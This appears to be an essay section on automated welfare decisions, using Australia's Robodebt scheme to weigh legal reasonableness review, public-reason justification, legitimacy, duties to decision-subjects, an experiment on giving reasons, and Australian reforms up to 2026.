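Robodebt used a wrong formula, had no lawful basis, and gave people no reasons that responded to what they said. Better software could have fixed the formula, but only with better data. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday, and a program with those records would find Sam's debt and raise none against Jess. Without those records, even a sophisticated model could only estimate a person's earnings from other people's working patterns. If its estimates were correct for nine people in ten, it would still produce false claims against about 40,000 people out of 400,000.

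Correct figures for each fortnight would also have removed the court's objection to the debts, as would a law making benefits depend on annual income. Under such a law, averaging would have been both correct and lawful, and Jess would have known in advance that her old wages would reduce her benefit. But Parliament had chosen a fortnightly test, which helps people as soon as they lose their income. The software in effect applied an annual test that Parliament had not approved.

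Better software would help least with the failure to give reasons. When Jess says she was not working in those months, someone needs to check this and either accept it or explain why they don't. A more accurate system would put fewer people in her position, but it would still make mistakes, for instance if an employer recorded her last pay in the wrong fortnight. Someone would have to be able to correct the record, and to change the software if the same mistake kept happening.

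### Reasonableness review in the courts

Judges often have to decide whether an official's decision was reasonable without remaking it. The classic English case is *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). A town council had allowed a cinema to open on Sundays only if it admitted no children under 15, and the owners objected. Lord Greene held that a court could intervene if the council had ignored something it had to consider, had considered something irrelevant, or had made a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have reached it. The owners lost. Another council could lawfully have let the children in, so the test leaves room for reasonable disagreement.

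A court that looked only for absurd results might uphold Jess's debt. A debt of $5,850 is not absurd, and Sam really owes that much. The problem is how the government calculated Jess's debt, and the Supreme Court of Canada's approach in *Canada v Vavilov* (2019) is better suited to detecting that problem.

Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies who were living under false identities. An official cancelled his certificate of citizenship, relying on an exception for the children of people who work for foreign governments. The court found this unreasonable because the official had not dealt with strong arguments that the exception covered only the children of people with diplomatic immunity. It held that a reasonable decision rests on a coherent chain of reasoning and is justified by the relevant facts and law. Officials must respond to the main arguments people make, and explain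 themselves more fully when the consequences are severe. A decision made for bad reasons is not reasonable just because good reasons could have led to the same result.

Jess's debt clearly fails this test. Her annual income does not show what she earned in a particular fortnight, the law required evidence about those fortnights, and nobody answered her when she said she had been out of work. Australian courts could reach the same conclusion without the Canadian test, because the High Court of Australia had already held in 2013 that a decision can be unreasonable if it lacks "an evident and intelligible justification".

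A program could carry out part of such a review, such as checking the arithmetic or flagging a decision letter that does not mention an argument the recipient made. Whether the letter answers the argument well enough is a matter of judgement. *Vavilov* also counts against software that reaches a result one way and then searches for an acceptable justification, as Benzmüller and Lomfeld's proposed governor might, because a court wants the actual reasons for the decision.

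A serious practical weakness of court review is that somebody has to sue. Few people will sue over a debt of a few hundred dollars, and Robodebt ran for about three years before the Federal Court ruled on it.

### Which justifications count

An agency that has to give reasons could give ones that only it finds convincing. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, considers a bank whose software rejects a loan application. The bank might defend the decision by pointing to the software's past success, and the applicant might reply that it is unfair to judge her by how other people behaved. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, anyone with unusual views can block even a careful and accurate system.

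Binns argues from public reason that whoever uses the software must defend both its factual assumptions and its values in terms that all reasonable people could accept. This standard also limits complaints. If landlords used to favour members of one religion and a new scoring system removes that bias, a member of that religion who now finds it harder to rent a flat cannot demand the lost advantage back on grounds that everyone could share.

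One objection is that democratic laws already impose these limits on software. Binns replies that legislators cannot foresee how every system will behave, and that having to account for a particular system can reveal that it breaks the law. Robodebt supports his argument, because the law already ruled out debts without proper evidence, yet the government kept raising them until Amato challenged hers in court.

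Another objection is that some software is too complicated to explain. Binns thinks we may decide that a justification fails by default if the only explanation available is that a neural network produced the result. By contrast, people could easily understand Robodebt's division by 26 and still have no reason to accept that Jess owed money.

No reasonable person, whatever their values, would accept a false statement about when Jess worked as a reason to charge her. But many disputes about welfare software are harder. For example, an agency might have 1,000 mismatches and a model that estimates how likely each is to be a real debt. If it pursued every case above 60%, it would find 300 real debts and accuse 100 innocent people. If it pursued only those above 90%, it would find 150 real debts and accuse 10 innocent people. Citizens could defend either policy with public reasons, such as protecting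 taxpayers' money or protecting people from false accusations.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, criticise Binns on these grounds. Rawls meant public reason mainly for constitutional essentials, where he thought citizens shared enough to reach answers. Choosing an acceptable error rate depends on detailed and disputed facts, so shared reasons often cannot settle it. Stone and Mittelstadt allow an exception for systems that have become part of society's basic structure. A national welfare system may well qualify, but that would not make it easier to choose between 60% and 90%. Public reason is therefore better at ruling out bad justifications, including Robodebt's, than at choosing among good ones.

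### Who may decide

Stone and Mittelstadt also argue that accuracy, fairness, efficiency and expertise cannot make a system legitimate. By legitimacy they mean that whoever holds power over people is entitled to it. You might manage your friend's money better than she does, but this doesn't entitle you to take control of it. Similarly, perfect accuracy alone would not give an agency, or a company it hired, the right to use a debt program.

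When an organisation automates a decision, its existing powers often carry over, so a lawful employer does not need new permission each time it buys software. But automation can create new powers. When American courts began using COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, its developer Northpointe gained influence over who stays in jail before trial. For cases like this, Stone and Mittelstadt cautiously favour democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over the decision. Its advantage is that it can settle questions on which people continue to disagree, such as the choice of threshold.

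Elected ministers approved Robodebt, but that did not make it democratically authorised, because ministers have to act within the laws that Parliament passes, and no law allowed them to treat an average as proof. Parliament could have solved part of the problem by legislating an annual income test, but no law could have made it true that Jess had earned $1,000 in a fortnight when she had no job.

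### Duties to the person affected

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) begin with how someone makes a decision rather than how they explain it afterwards. A judge who decides bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant even if she admits it. She owes him "due consideration", which means using a procedure that responds to his moral claims.

Part of this duty concerns evidence. A program that predicts reoffending accurately on average might rate a defendant as high risk because of his long criminal record. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his behaviour and that surgeons have removed it. The program has no input for this testimony, but it would be unfair for the judge to ignore it. Grant and colleagues conclude that good average accuracy does not excuse ignoring readily available evidence that would help a particular person. Centrelink had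 such evidence in its own files, because people like Jess had reported their income every fortnight.

Officials must also give proper weight to what they learn, such as a promise they have made. Grant and colleagues argue that some decisions require a person who thinks about the case and takes responsibility for it. They imagine a court that replaces each juror with a model of that juror. Each model receives the same evidence, applies the same rules and always produces the verdict its juror would have given. They think this would still wrong the defendant, because no fellow citizen would have taken responsibility for convicting him.

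The example shows that even a perfect prediction of people's verdicts would leave something out, but it is less decisive than it looks. A defendant who would otherwise wait two years in jail for a jury might prefer the models, and Grant and colleagues accept that such advantages could sometimes outweigh the duty. Some welfare calculations probably don't need a conscientious human either. If Jess and Centrelink agree about her wages, a program can do the subtraction. A person seems more necessary when Jess disputes the facts, or when Sam does owe $5,850 but would lose his home if he repaid it all at once. Putting an official's name on the letter would not be enough, because an official who always defers to the software adds no judgment of their own.

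### An experiment on giving reasons

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether giving reasons makes official decisions seem fairer. They recruited 4,250 people in Germany, a sample that matched the population by age, gender and education. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother who applied for a bilingual daycare place, and a student who applied for a master's course. Participants then saw the authority's decision in each case and rated on seven-point scales how fair it was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. The researchers averaged the two ratings.

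Half the participants read decisions by a human official, and half read fully automated ones. The researchers also varied the reasons given. Some participants saw only the result, some also saw an uninformative statement that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations", and some also saw the general rule. The rest saw the result, the rule and a reason specific to the case, which was either the cause of the result (the daycare centres the mother had chosen were full) or what would have changed it (she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away).

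The table shows how many points each kind of reason added, compared with giving none.

| Reason | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Rule and cause of the result | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Rule and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |

Overall, participants rated automated decisions about 0.4 points less fair than human ones. Giving specific reasons improved the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human decisions, reducing the gap to about 0.2 points. The remaining gap was still statistically significant in the daycare case, but no longer in the asylum and university cases.

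This is good evidence that people care about reasons specific to their case. But the empty reference to regulations also raised the ratings. In the university case, when a human decided, participants thought the empty reference was as fair as the specific reasons. An agency that wanted only to seem fair could therefore get some of the same increase in ratings by citing regulations without explaining its decision.

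The specific reasons were also simple, and participants could not check or dispute them. A Robodebt letter could have told Jess that she owed money because she had earned $1,000 a fortnight. That reason would have been specific and easy to understand, but false. Strangers who read the letter might well have thought it fair. Stone and Mittelstadt warn against confusing the public's belief that a power is legitimate with actual legitimacy. Henning and Langenbach measured only perceptions and note that their results may not extend to more complex or contested decisions.

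### The charge of a double standard

Human officials are not very transparent either. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics often hold software to a standard that people could not meet. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it. A judge may settle on the outcome that seems fair and then look for a precedent to support it. People are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing explanations afterwards. Nobody asks a judge to explain what her neurons were doing, so Zerilli and colleagues see no reason to demand the equivalent from a neural network.

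They support a right to an explanation, but they think it should be the kind that people ordinarily give for their actions, usually a few sentences about the most important considerations. A stricter requirement could do harm. In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed delaying systems that could not fully explain decisions with a substantial effect on people's lives. If those systems are more accurate or less prejudiced than officials, people would get worse decisions during the delay.

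A program will usually treat identical claims alike, while two officials may treat them differently because one of them is tired. Biased data can also be easier to correct than a prejudice someone has held for decades. Officials were already using income averaging before Robodebt, so automation did not introduce the bad formula.

Grant and colleagues reply that their argument applies to people too. If officials are likely to use bad evidence, that is a reason not to rely on them. However, it does not justify using an opaque program instead, because a simpler model whose rules people can inspect is often available. They cite research suggesting that such models often predict better than human experts and about as well as opaque models. They add that people and models need not be held to the same standard. Jurors may deliberate in secret partly because publicity would expose them to pressure,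 but a model of a juror does not need that protection.

The reply is convincing against opaque software, but a model that people can inspect is not enough. Robodebt's formula was very simple, which made its mistake easy to find. Lawyers did find it, but the government kept using the formula for years.

Zerilli and colleagues' own standard, which asks no more of software than of a competent official, is more useful here. Suppose Jess asks an ordinary official why she owes $5,850, and he answers that this is what she would owe if she had worked all year. She says that she didn't. He may not know how his own brain works, but he can look at her payslips and change his mind. If he refuses, she can complain to his manager, and his mistake affects only the people whose files he handles. Robodebt repeated one mistake across the country and offered most people no such conversation, so it would fail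 even this standard.

### Australian reforms up to 2026

Australia still automates welfare decisions. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the government has asked the Attorney-General to develop rules for automated decisions across federal agencies. The Royal Commission's 57 recommendations included better legal and ethical governance of such decisions.

A newer system has caused similar complaints. Since November 2025, the health department has used a compulsory tool to decide how much support older people receive. Human assessors collect the information, but they cannot override the result. Some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse were put in a lower category of support. A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill requiring such tools to support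 assessors' professional judgement rather than replace it, but iTnews reported that the lower house had yet to pass it.

An override would let an assessor respond to someone whose illness does not fit the form. It would not correct the tool for everyone else, and assessors with too little time may rarely use it. The department would also need to record why assessors override the tool and change it when the same reason recurs.

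Another bill would go further in the opposite direction by letting computers make "evaluative determinations" in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people. The government's explanatory memorandum defines these as including exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill lacks adequate safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review.

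Robodebt made mistakes about facts that a payslip could show. The disability scheme pays for support that is "reasonable and necessary", and a payslip can't show whether a second weekly visit from a carer meets that standard. If a program refuses the visit, the person needs to be able to explain what the visit would let her do, and to get an answer from someone with the power to approve it.
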